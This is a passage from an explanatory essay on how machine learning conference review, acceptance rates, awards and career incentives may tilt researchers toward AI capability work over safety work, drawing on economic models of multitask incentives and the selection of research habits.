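# How conference review and citation incentives shape which AI capability results get pursued

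## How machine learning conferences select papers, and why careers depend on them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by people. Its researchers publish mainly at three yearly conferences: NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Researchers submit papers, other researchers review them, and roughly a quarter get in. Universities and companies consider these acceptances when they hire, and give more weight to papers that won a prize or that many later papers cite. How these conferences choose papers therefore has some influence on what researchers work on, and researchers disagree about whether that influence favours making AI systems more capable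 over making them safer.

### Why conferences and not journals

In computer science, the conference paper is usually the finished paper, whereas in most sciences researchers discuss work in progress at conferences and publish the finished paper in a journal. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that many computer science conferences review full papers, not just abstracts, and that researchers often rank these conferences as high as journals or higher.

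The calendar helps to explain the preference. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set a deadline of 6 May for full papers and a decision date of 24 September, twenty weeks later. Journals take papers year-round and have no week when the whole field gathers to see them. ICML (2026) counted 20,456 people on site by the opening day of its July meeting in Seoul, where general registration had sold out for the first time.

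Machine learning has respected journals, but their authors come to the conferences to find an audience. NeurIPS (2026) included 88 journal papers in its 2026 programme, most of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, to give them "increased visibility". Its main track had accepted 5,290 papers the year before.

Readers rarely have to wait for the conference to see a paper, because NeurIPS lets authors post a version online before and during review. Acceptance mostly adds evidence that several independent reviewers judged that the paper met a standard. A hiring committee without time to read a candidate's dozen papers can count acceptances instead, using them as a proxy for quality. Kim and colleagues call peer review a high-stakes activity that influences researchers' careers, funding and later opportunities.

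The way conferences penalise bad reviewing is some evidence of how much authors want their papers accepted. Reviewers are unpaid and often late, and conferences try to discipline them by threatening their own submissions. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the chairs reversed decisions in 11 cases because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. At ICLR 2026, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors and reviewers. ICLR (2026) says it soon received reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment, and that reviewers felt pressure to change their scores. Many of the cases came from people outside the ICLR community, which makes the episode weaker evidence about ordinary authors.

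### One paper's way through review

Suppose a doctoral student and a supervisor have found a cheaper way to train a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a passage or answer a question. They want to submit the result to NeurIPS 2026. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes what happens next.

They start by choosing a track, a separate stream with its own call for papers. Besides the main track, NeurIPS has one for evaluations and datasets and one for position papers, which argue for a view about the field instead of reporting a new method or result. The student's paper belongs in the main track. It may run to nine pages plus references and appendices, and it must not reveal who wrote it, because reviewing is double-blind, meaning authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names. The authors also fill in a checklist on matters such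 as reproducibility and ethics, and choose a contribution type (general, theory, use-inspired, concept and feasibility, or negative results), which reviewers use to interpret the criteria. If a paper breaks the rules on length or anonymity, the organisers may reject it without a full review, which is called desk rejection.

Reviewers then bid by marking the papers they would like to read, and software matches papers to reviewers. The software excludes anyone with a conflict of interest, such as a former adviser, a recent co-author or a colleague at the same institution. In 2025 the chairs gave bids less weight because they had evidence that some reviewers were acting in bad faith. Many of the student's reviewers will have their own papers in the same round. ICML requires qualified authors who submit papers to review as well.

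Each reviewer writes a summary and an assessment, then gives marks from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality. The reviewer also gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and a confidence score from 1 to 5 for how sure they are. Papers at the large conferences typically get three to five reviews, according to *Rejoinder* (2026), a statistical discussion of author self-assessment at ICML. *Rejoinder* adds that the average score, displayed prominently on the reviewing website, anchors attention and shapes later decisions. A reviewer who suspects an ethical problem can flag the paper for an additional ethics review, in which specialists comment on the paper but cannot reject it.

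The reviews go to an area chair, a senior reviewer who weighs them and recommends acceptance or rejection. In 2026, NeurIPS added a step before the authors reply, in which the area chair writes them a short first verdict identifying the objections that matter. The student might learn that a missing comparison with a standard method will get the paper rejected, and that a request for one more experiment can go unanswered. In *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026), the NeurIPS organisers tell area chairs that this verdict is in effect a promise to the authors.

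The authors may answer each review in up to 10,000 characters. They can report new results but cannot upload a revised paper. The reviewers and the area chair then discuss the paper, first with the authors and then without them. A reviewer who raises a score after the reply has not always been persuaded. The 2025 chairs noticed that some reviewers did so just to end a long exchange, and were then silent or critical once the authors could no longer see the conversation.

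The area chair now writes a final recommendation and discusses it with a senior area chair, who oversees about ten area chairs. The program chairs, who run the review process, make the final decision. None of them has to follow the reviewers' scores. Most decisions at NeurIPS 2025 did match the scores, but the chairs often accepted papers that an area chair had argued for against the reviewers, and they rejected some highly rated papers after an area chair found a serious flaw late. NeurIPS tells its area chairs that their judgment "largely determines our program", and in 2025 each handled about 13 submissions.

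If the paper gets in, the student will probably present it as a poster, standing beside it in a hall while people walk past. NeurIPS 2025 made about 3.2% of submissions spotlights, which distinguishes them from ordinary posters, and gave 0.36% an oral, a talk to an audience. The share of orals was higher at ICLR, whose *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 224, a little over 1% of submissions. ICLR also named two outstanding papers and one honourable mention in 2026, and gave its Test of Time award, which recognises ten years of influence rather than the original review scores, to two papers from its 2016 conference.

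If a conference rejects the paper, the authors can revise it and submit it to the next one. NeurIPS forbids submitting a paper to another archival venue while it is under review, so a rejection sets a student back several months in a doctorate that lasts only a few years.

Luck plays a large part in which papers are accepted. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of its submissions to two separate committees. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) recount in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* that in each experiment, a paper that got past one committee had only about an even chance of getting past the other. The committees agreed even less about the best work. In 2021 each chose between 25 and 29 papers for a spotlight or an oral, and only 3 papers were on both lists. These experiments measured only agreement, so they don't show which committee was right. They do suggest that the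 fate of a borderline paper depends a good deal on who reviews it. One would expect authors near the borderline to respond by submitting more papers, or by writing papers that give a random reviewer little to object to.

### How many papers get in

The latest rounds with full results look much alike. The number of reviewers for ICLR counts those who delivered at least one review.

| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Share accepted | Reviewers | Area chairs |
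|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 (main track) | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% | 20,518 | 1,663 |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% | 18,054 | 1,634 |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% | 17,886 | 1,728 |

The ICML total includes 743 position papers. *Rejoinder* gives a higher count for the same conference, 26,600 valid submissions, possibly from an earlier stage of the process. NeurIPS 2026 received more submissions than any of them, 30,709 by the count that Arbuzov and colleagues cite. It is scheduled for 6 to 13 December in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris (NeurIPS, 2026).

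A conference's acceptance rate depends on which submissions are counted. ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions, of which the organisers desk-rejected 779 and authors withdrew 5,042. ICLR reports that 13,763 submissions received a decision, with 5,355 accepted and 8,408 rejected. (Subtracting desk rejections and withdrawals leaves 13,704, a small discrepancy that doesn't affect the comparison here.) ICLR describes its 27.4% acceptance rate as a share of decisions, but that figure is 5,355 divided by all 19,525 valid submissions. As a share of the 13,763 decisions, the rate is 38.9%.

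Which figure is better depends on when the 5,042 papers were withdrawn. If nobody had read them yet, it would be odd to count them as failures. But ICLR reports 76,139 reviews, an average of 5.5 for each paper with a decision, which is more than the usual three to five. The average over all valid submissions is 3.9. Most likely, reviewers had already assessed many of the withdrawn papers, and their authors saw the scores and left before the formal rejection. On that reading, 27.4% is close to a new submission's chance of acceptance, and 38.9% is the rate for papers whose authors stayed to the end. Withdrawals also matter when comparing two kinds of research, because if authors in one area withdraw more readily after bad reviews, any count that leaves out withdrawals will make that area look more successful than it is.

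Growth in submissions has changed the process more than any rule has. ICLR had roughly 490 submissions in 2017, according to *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026), and forty times as many in 2026. ICML submissions rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and ICLR 2027 looks likely to receive more than 60,000. Several conferences have begun to limit how many papers an author may submit. Conferences are also accepting more papers, but acceptances have not always kept pace with submissions. ICLR accepted 1,653 more papers in 2026 than in 2025, yet its acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27%. NeurIPS maintains that venue size played a negligible role in its 2025 decisions.

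Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that reviewing for NeurIPS 2026 took 184,000 hours, or 92 years of full-time work, assuming two hours per review. Conferences are recruiting more widely to find enough reviewers. The 2025 NeurIPS chairs accepted more self-nominated area chairs, many of them new to the role, and warned that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming. Parts of AI safety are young enough for that warning to apply.

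### Capability work and safety work

Capability work is research whose main result is that an AI system performs tasks better, faster or more cheaply. Safety work is research meant to understand, detect or reduce harmful or unintended behaviour in AI systems. Because the first definition depends on a paper's result and the second on its purpose, a single paper can satisfy both, and many papers satisfy neither. Studies of the field define the boundary differently, so their counts of safety papers differ.

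Some papers are capability work on any definition. *The Polar Express*, which received the honourable mention at ICLR 2026, gives a faster way to carry out one calculation inside Muon, an algorithm for training neural networks. In tests on a small language model, the method consistently reduced prediction error. The student's cheaper training method is also capability work.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, one of the two outstanding papers at the same conference, is harder to classify. Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations with large language models. In some, the user stated the whole task at the start. In others, the user revealed the same kind of task bit by bit, as people tend to do in practice. Performance was 39% lower on average across six tasks when the user revealed the task gradually. The models lost little of their underlying ability but became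 much less reliable. They made assumptions early, offered a solution too soon and did not recover from a wrong turn. A researcher could classify the paper as safety research, since it documents unintended behaviour in systems that people rely on. A company could equally use it as a list of defects to fix in its next product, which would make that product more capable.

Training from human feedback is the best-known case that is hard to classify as either safety or capability work. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (NeurIPS 2022), by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, described the method. People first wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained a language model to imitate them. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the team used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer.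 Finally, the team adjusted the language model to score well on that prediction. The resulting model gave truthful answers more often and produced less toxic text, as safety researchers had hoped. It was also far more useful, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Methods of this kind went on to make chatbots into mass-market products. The paper is therefore both a success for safety research and an example of that research speeding up the capability progress that safety researchers worry about, but anyone tallying papers has to count it as one or the other.

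Some research is neither capability nor safety work. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, the other outstanding paper at ICLR 2026, studies how compactly a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can describe a formal language. The work is mathematical and does not improve any system. One by-product is a proof that checking even simple properties of transformers is intractable in general. That is an obstacle to guaranteeing a model's behaviour by proof, but safety is not the paper's main subject. Theory of this sort takes up part of every conference programme, so a low share of safety papers does not by itself mean a high share of capability papers.

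A researcher choosing between these kinds of work has four rewards to consider: conference acceptance, awards, citations and jobs. These reinforce one another, since a prize draws readers and a well-cited paper helps its authors get hired. There are different views on whether the rewards together draw people toward capability work and away from safety work. One is that they do, because reviewers, prize committees and employers value better performance over safer behaviour. Another is that they favour whatever is easy to measure, and that capability gains do well because they can be scored on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A third is that companies decide which capabilities anyone pursues, through their computing power, money and hiring, and that conferences have little influence.

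## The view that the system rewards capability gains over safety

The argument that academic rewards favour capability work comes largely from researchers who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) applies to AI the methods engineers use to prevent accidents in other dangerous industries. Accident analysts today look beyond the part that broke to the conditions that made a failure more likely, such as pressure to deliver quickly or an underfunded safety team. Hendrycks and Mazeika count a field's incentives among these conditions and ask whether people are rewarded for improving safety even when the improvement does nothing for capabilities.

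Hendrycks and Mazeika are also concerned about timing. The designers of many early Internet protocols did not build in security, and engineers have been patching them ever since. The two cite a report for the US Department of Defense estimating that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. If researchers neglect safety while the basic designs are still undecided, adding it later will be harder and sometimes impossible.

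Hendrycks and Mazeika object to the balance between capability and safety research, not to capability research itself. They think a more capable system could be either safer or more dangerous, and they warn against treating the two kinds of research as opposed. But advancing general capabilities is, in their words, "obviously not neglected", so one more researcher adds less there than in safety.

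### The premises and what would refute them

Laid out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Researchers' careers depend on getting papers accepted at the main conferences.
2. Reviewers can check a higher benchmark score quickly.
3. Safety improvements rarely have an agreed score.
4. The benefits of safer AI fall on everyone, while the credit for a paper goes to its authors.

Conclusion: researchers move their effort from safety to capabilities.

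Nobody in this story has to dislike safety research. Reviewers only have to be busy, and authors only have to want jobs.

The claim that careers depend on acceptance is the easiest part of this view to believe, because hiring committees use acceptances as a proxy for quality. It would still be wrong if acceptance merely went to people who were going to succeed anyway. Because reviewing involves luck, someone could test this by comparing researchers whose papers were narrowly accepted with those whose papers were narrowly rejected, and following both groups for several years. If they did equally well, acceptance itself would matter little to careers.

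An experiment could also test whether reviewers favour what they can check quickly. In the two hours that Arbuzov and colleagues allow for a review, a reviewer can easily read a table in which a new method beats five older ones on a familiar benchmark. A claim that a monitoring method would catch a deceptive model takes longer to judge, because the reviewer has to decide whether the test resembled the real danger. A conference could send reviewers two versions of the same paper, one with a record score and one without, and compare the marks. Equal marks would cast doubt on the premise.

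*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites related evidence from research proposals. Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to proposals and found that highly novel ones received lower scores. This fits the idea that evaluators mark down work they find hard to categorize. But novel work isn't necessarily safety work, and an unusual capability paper might be marked down just as much.

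The claim that safety lacks agreed scores is true of only some safety topics. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves call anomaly detection a concrete, measurable problem. Anomaly detection means noticing when an input is unlike anything in a system's training data, and researchers score a detector by how reliably it ranks unusual inputs above ordinary ones. Hendrycks and Mazeika also expect a problem to be more tractable once it has a benchmark and researchers are making progress on it. If the argument is right, safety topics with agreed scores should grow faster than those without them. Equal growth would suggest that scores have little effect on how fast a topic grows.

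Giving safety a score doesn't fully solve the problem either. One team might improve a model's safety score without changing its general abilities, while another trains a more capable model whose safety score rises as a by-product. If both report record scores, a reviewer who looks only at the safety benchmark will give them equal credit. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the second team's gain in general abilities a capabilities externality. They show that image classifiers with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, also tend to detect anomalies better without any special effort. Some methods improve anomaly detection without improving accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika want authors to measure both.

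Truthfulness is a harder case. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide it into accuracy (being right), calibration (having the right degree of confidence) and honesty (reporting what the model internally represents as true). Raising accuracy is plainly capability work, but an author can still improve a truthfulness score that way. Accuracy also already has plenty of benchmarks.

The gap between who benefits and who gets the credit is the weakest premise as stated. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect researchers to neglect problems whose externalities (benefits or costs to people outside a transaction) are spread thinly over many people. But a published method for training models more cheaply also helps everyone, including the authors' competitors. The premise can explain a tilt toward capabilities only if the gap is wider for safety. It probably is, since companies can sell a more capable model, but nobody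 can charge the public for preventing a catastrophe. The premise would fail if employers paid as much for safety results as for capability results of similar difficulty.

Equal acceptance rates for safety and capability papers would not refute the argument, because authors choose topics before they submit. If safety papers had a harder time in review, less committed authors would leave the topic, and those who remained might write better papers than average. The acceptance rates could then match even though reviewers were harder on safety. Testing the argument would require comparing papers of similar quality or observing what authors do after a rule changes.

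### Measured and unmeasured work

The conclusion also assumes that time spent on capabilities comes out of time for safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied the general case of a worker with several tasks, or one task with several aspects, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Their leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expect teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In the model both can happen, because pay affects how workers divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

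The worker in the model chooses how much effort to put into each task. Effort is tiring or takes away leisure, and pay rises in proportion to measured performance. The worker adds effort to a task until the pay for a little more would only just make up for the added burden. Holmstrom and Milgrom give special attention to the case where this burden depends only on total effort. An extra hour is then equally tiring on either task, so the worker will do both only if an extra hour on each would raise pay by the same amount.

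An invented example shows how sharp this result is. Let e1 be a researcher's effort on capability work and e2 the effort on safety work, and let the total cost be (e1 + e2)² / 2. Each unit of capability work, which benchmarks measure, brings a reward of 1.0. Each unit of unmeasured safety work brings 0.9, made up of slower and less certain things such as colleagues' respect and personal satisfaction. The researcher therefore maximises

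1.0 × e1 + 0.9 × e2 − (e1 + e2)² / 2.

Moving a unit of effort from safety to capabilities raises the researcher's reward by 0.1 without increasing total effort, so all effort goes to capabilities. The researcher stops at e1 = 1.0, where the burden of one more unit would equal its reward. If the reward for capability work falls to 0.8, all effort moves to safety and the researcher stops at e2 = 0.9, a tenth less total effort than before.

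On these assumptions, a slight preference among reviewers is enough to make every researcher leave an area. People who think so also tend to expect small changes in the rewards to have large effects. The forum post *Reshaping the AI Industry* makes the same assumption about effort when it counts every hour gained for alignment, the part of safety that tries to give AI systems the intended goals, as an hour lost to capabilities.

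Real researchers are less interchangeable than that. Someone who has spent a month on one problem may find a change refreshing, and may have a student or a half-finished idea that suits only the other one. A more general cost is (e1² + e2² + 2k × e1 × e2) / 2, where k measures how strongly the tasks compete. At k = 1 this is the cost used above. At k = 0, effort on one task doesn't make the other any more tiring. When both tasks receive some effort, the solution for capability work is

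e1 = (r1 − k × r2) / (1 − k²),

where r1 and r2 are the rewards for capability and safety work. Swapping r1 and r2 gives the formula for e2. The table keeps the safety reward at 0.9 and cuts the capability reward from 1.0 to 0.8.

| Competition between tasks (k) | Capability effort, reward 1.0 | Safety effort, reward 1.0 | Capability effort, reward 0.8 | Safety effort, reward 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
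| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The cut raises safety effort by a quarter at k = 0.5, where the researcher does both kinds of work throughout, but has no effect on it at k = 0. The effect of conference rewards on safety therefore depends heavily on k, which nobody can work out from a list of accepted papers. One way to estimate k would be to follow researchers who win a large safety grant and see how much capability work they give up.

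The tasks might even help each other, which corresponds to a negative k. A researcher who has trained large language models may find it easier to study how they fail. At k = −0.5, the same cut in the capability reward lowers safety effort from 1.87 to 1.73. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the related objection that researchers must advance capabilities to study some long-term safety problems. They reply that there are already plenty of safety problems to work on, and that safety researchers can leave capability gains to everyone else and use the resulting systems. That seems right for researchers who can get access to the systems. It is less convincing for methods such as training from human feedback, where one experiment produced both the safety and capability results.

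Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that when an employer cannot measure an important task, one way to get more of it is to pay less for the task that competes with it. In the example, if the employer can measure capability work perfectly, the best payment for it equals its value to the employer minus k times the value of safety work. If both values are 1 and k is 0.5, the employer should pay 0.5 for capability work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage, with no bonus for measured results, can be best when the unmeasured task is essential.

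The model has an employer, but conferences have no equivalent. Program chairs decide what to accept, universities and companies decide whom to hire, and readers decide what to cite. None of them can set the overall reward for capability work, even if all of them would like more safety research. Pay in the model also rises smoothly with performance, whereas a paper is either accepted or rejected. A slightly better score may therefore help a paper near the bar a great deal, but it does little for one well above it. Because of these differences, the model is useful for predicting the direction of the pressure but not its size.

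### Researchers with convictions

Many researchers would say they work on what interests them or what they think the world needs, rather than what conferences reward, and they could often earn more elsewhere. Some think catastrophic risk from AI is too speculative to study. In a 2022 essay with Thomas Woodside, Hendrycks explained that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) was for an academic audience, much of which would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk (a risk that could permanently destroy humanity's prospects). If researchers choose their topics out of conviction, changing what conferences reward won't accomplish much.

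The economic model can account for some of this by treating conviction as a reward that varies between people. In a simple example, researchers can do only one kind of work, and their rewards for safety work are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. If the reward for capability work is 1.0, half of them choose it. If it falls to 0.8, only 30% do. The one in five who switch were close to indifferent, and the rest could truthfully say that the change in reward made no difference to them.

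A more radical reply is that rewards can shape a field even if no individual responds to them. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) made this argument about sloppy methods in the social and biomedical sciences in *The natural selection of bad science*. In their account, research habits vary between laboratories, and some lead to more publications and so to more jobs. Students pick up habits from their supervisors, and other researchers copy successful peers. These are the conditions for natural selection, so habits that produce publications will spread even if every scientist is honest and doing their best.

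Smaldino and McElreath tested the logic with a simulation of 100 laboratories. Each laboratory repeatedly tests hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and detects a true one 80% of the time. The laboratories differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false positives, on a scale from 1 to 100. Careful work takes longer, and in the basic version only positive results get published. From time to time an old laboratory closes and a new one copies the methods of a successful one, with small random changes.

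Effort collapses in the simulation because careless laboratories publish more and so have more descendants, even though no laboratory chooses to be careless. Under the simulation's formulas, a laboratory at the starting effort of 75 begins a study in about 63% of periods, and 12.5% of its tests come out positive. It publishes about 8 papers in 100 periods, and roughly 36% of them report effects that don't exist. At the minimum effort of 1, a laboratory begins a study every period and 68% of its tests come out positive, so it publishes 68 papers in 100 periods, of which 88% are wrong.

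In the simulation, replication did not stop effort from falling to its minimum, even when half of all studies repeated earlier work and a laboratory lost 100 times what a result had earned if it failed to replicate. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the model from its written description and found a coding error that affected one set of runs. With the error fixed, laboratories did almost nothing but replications for a time, then abandoned them as careless original work became more rewarding. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) confirmed in a correction to their paper that the main conclusion still held. The decline isn't inevitable, however. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, studied changes that could slow it, including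 publishing negative results.

Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists, covering research from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect small effects was only 24%, and it had not improved even though experts had urged larger studies for half a century. Smaldino and McElreath call this evidence persuasive but not conclusive. It gives reason to doubt that urging researchers to do better will be enough to change machine learning.

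This argument concerns how carefully scientists work. Applying it to their choice of topic is a further step, but the conditions it depends on plausibly hold there too. Research groups differ in how much safety work they do, and students usually take up their supervisor's subject. If safety papers are harder to publish, safety groups will produce fewer professors.

This kind of selection can be slow, though. Suppose half of all groups work on capabilities and half on safety, and each capability group produces 10% more successors. After ten academic generations, 72% of groups would work on capabilities. A generation lasts at least as long as a doctorate, so this would take about fifty years. With a 50% advantage, capability groups would reach 77% after three generations, or about fifteen years. ICLR submissions grew fortyfold between 2017 and 2026, too fast for most authors to have inherited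 their topics through a long line of supervisors. If selection explains much about the field today, it must work mainly through newcomers copying researchers who are already successful. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* adds that automation lets researchers adapt to rewards faster, which would also speed up copying.

Comparing the careers of doctoral students would test this view fairly directly. If those who wrote their theses on safety got research posts, and later trained students of their own, at the same rate as equally able students who worked on capabilities, career selection would not favor capabilities work.

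## The view that the system rewards whatever is easy to measure

Reviewers who trust benchmark scores may favour work they can check quickly, whether it is about capabilities or safety. If so, a safety paper with a clear score should do well, and a capability paper whose value nobody can measure yet should struggle. Capability work would still do better overall, but only because more of it comes with a score.

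If reviewers only want something to measure, building safety benchmarks would do a great deal to increase safety research, and nobody's values would have to change. But the benchmarks would do nothing for safety questions that no benchmark can capture. They might even draw researchers away from those questions, which is consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks.

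### Complaints about record scores

Machine learning researchers have complained for years that reviewers demand state-of-the-art results, meaning the best scores yet reported on a benchmark. Lockwood's *In Defense of the Paper* (2021) called the response "SotA-hacking", in which researchers change a model's settings more or less at random until the score rises, then credit the gain to a theoretical idea.

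In *The obsession with SOTA needs to stop*, Beckham (2022) complained that reviewers reject papers for missing a record the authors never claimed. Beckham doesn't object to chasing records in general, since people want the best available algorithm in a self-driving car, but argues that the comparisons are often unreliable. Authors may tune their own method carefully and barely tune the competing one, or report 95.09% against 95.01% without checking whether a second run would reverse the order. Reviewers who insist on a record would not value a careful study that finds no real difference between the methods.

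People whose papers were rejected have a motive to blame the reviewers, so it is useful to check their complaints against counts. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, searched the abstracts of accepted papers for "state of the art" and its variants. In 2025 the phrase appeared in 23% of abstracts at ICML, 24% at ICLR, 28% at NeurIPS and 41% at CVPR, a large computer vision conference. These counts miss papers that claim a record in other words and include papers that mention the state of the art only to criticise it. Oh also left out rejected papers, so the figures can't show whether claiming a record helps. Still, about three quarters of accepted papers at the three main conferences didn't use the phrase in their abstracts, which is hard to reconcile with the more sweeping complaints.

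Oh then examined how much a record means by comparing the top models in pairs on ten public leaderboards (rankings of systems by benchmark score). Each winner faced three lenient tests: whether its lead was more than negligible relative to the variation between tasks, whether it won more than 60% of the tasks, and whether reversing the result would require removing more than a fifth of the tasks. On average, more than half of the winners failed at least one test. A reviewer who relies on the top line of a table saves time but may learn little about which method is better.

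Reviewers also recognise evidence other than scores. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) argues that reviewers can reject a good idea because it lacks both large benchmark results and a strong theorem, even if the theorem would rest on assumptions that no real system meets. A small experiment that explains why a training method works has neither, although it could help people build more capable systems. If Diaz-Rodriguez is right, reviewers favour work backed by familiar kinds of evidence, and "easy to measure" is a slightly too narrow description of what they reward.

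Papers that refute earlier work are a more awkward case for this view. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, report that such papers are often harder to publish. Many reviewers are indifferent to the result being refuted, and a few helped produce it. In one of their examples, a researcher found that the inventors of Sophia, an algorithm for training language models, had compared it with a badly tuned rival. The researcher announced this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, believing that the field would not value one.

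A preference for capabilities doesn't explain that dispute, because both sides were doing capability work. Measurability doesn't explain it well either, because tuning the rival method properly and rerunning the comparison produces a score that is as easy to check as the original. Reviewers who undervalue a paper that does this probably want a new method, whatever the subject. But reviewers don't always undervalue such papers. A 2021 paper that questioned years of reported progress in deep reinforcement learning (training neural networks by trial and error) won an award.

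Schaeffer and colleagues also list well-known papers that conferences first rejected. In 2014, NeurIPS rejected knowledge distillation, a method for training a small model to imitate a large one. In 2024, it rejected a safety paper that later won a best paper award at ICLR 2025. The paper's senior author says its main contributions had not changed significantly. The list shows that famous capability papers get rejected too, but it is little evidence of why, because a process that depends so much on luck would produce a similar list anyway, and researchers can score distillation on any benchmark they like.

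### Ideas that arrive before their benchmark

*There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) traces the history behind these complaints. From 1956 to 1987, rival schools of AI coexisted without a shared way to settle who was right, and the field went through cycles of hype and disappointment. Then funders, most notably the US defence research agency DARPA, began organising research around common datasets, with hidden test answers and automatic scoring. After 2012, when a neural network trained on graphics chips won a contest on ImageNet by a wide margin, benchmark performance became the main sign of progress.

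Lotfi and colleagues think this worked very well, but they object to having only one rule for deciding which ideas survive. They borrow the word "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one function and later took on another, as when jaw bones in early mammals became bones of the middle ear. Ideas can also turn out to have unexpected uses, but only if somebody keeps working on them while they look uncompetitive. The "exaptation tax" is the loss of ideas that nobody kept working on.

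People who hold this view take their examples mostly from capability research. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a neural network with a form of memory, in 1997. It gathered citations slowly while the field preferred support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that did better on the benchmarks of the time. Years later the LSTM powered voice assistants. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones, did not claim to produce better images than existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for NeurIPS, but it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

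However, NeurIPS accepted that paper, and the LSTM was published. Abandoned ideas would be better evidence, but Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe them. They reply that people protect endangered species without knowing which ones will matter. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it doesn't show how large the loss is. A new approach also faces obstacles unrelated to reviewers, since an established method benefits from years of tuning and software development. Neural networks for translation existed in the 1990s but started to win on benchmarks only once computing power, data and training methods had improved enough. In that case, the benchmarks may have accurately reflected what worked at the time.

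### Safety work with and without scores

According to Lotfi and colleagues, safety is harder to benchmark than capability because people have to work out and agree on the standards for calling a system safe or aligned, while whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is asking. They say better engineering won't remove this difficulty. If this is true of most safety research, a bias against work that is hard to measure is in practice a bias against safety, and the two are difficult to tell apart.

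Some safety research is easy to measure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews about 210 safety benchmarks, so researchers have plenty of scores to choose from. Many of these scores are poor guides to real danger. About 68% of the benchmarks test isolated, single exchanges with a model, which is not how people use these systems where safety matters most. The review calls the result a "proxy-of-a-proxy", because researchers first reduce a danger to a set of prompts and then reduce the model's answers to a number. A hurried conference reviewer may not mind these weaknesses, since a paper's chances depend on reporting a score that went up.

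*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that the usual incentives reward average-case improvements and undervalue extreme risks. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations. A benchmark of 1,000 conversations has about a 0.1% chance of catching it. A method that made the model slightly more polite could achieve a record score on that benchmark, while one that removed the fault completely would almost certainly leave the score unchanged.

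Some safety questions have no good test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) points out that nobody can safely put an advanced system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty, and judge whether the substitute is close enough to what they care about. There are no clear criteria for that judgment, and people make systematic errors in it.

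Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, sorts alignment research by how other people can evaluate it. They can check some of it with experiments or formal methods. Carlsmith calls research conceptual when neither helps much. An argument about what goals a system far more capable than today's would develop is probably conceptual, while a filter that blocks harmful requests is easy to test. A reviewer who cares only about measurability would treat these two pieces of safety work quite differently.

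### The game between authors and reviewers

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, by Liu and colleagues, treats reviewers' habits as a response to what authors do. It presents an evolutionary game, a model in which people gradually switch to whichever practice benefits them more.

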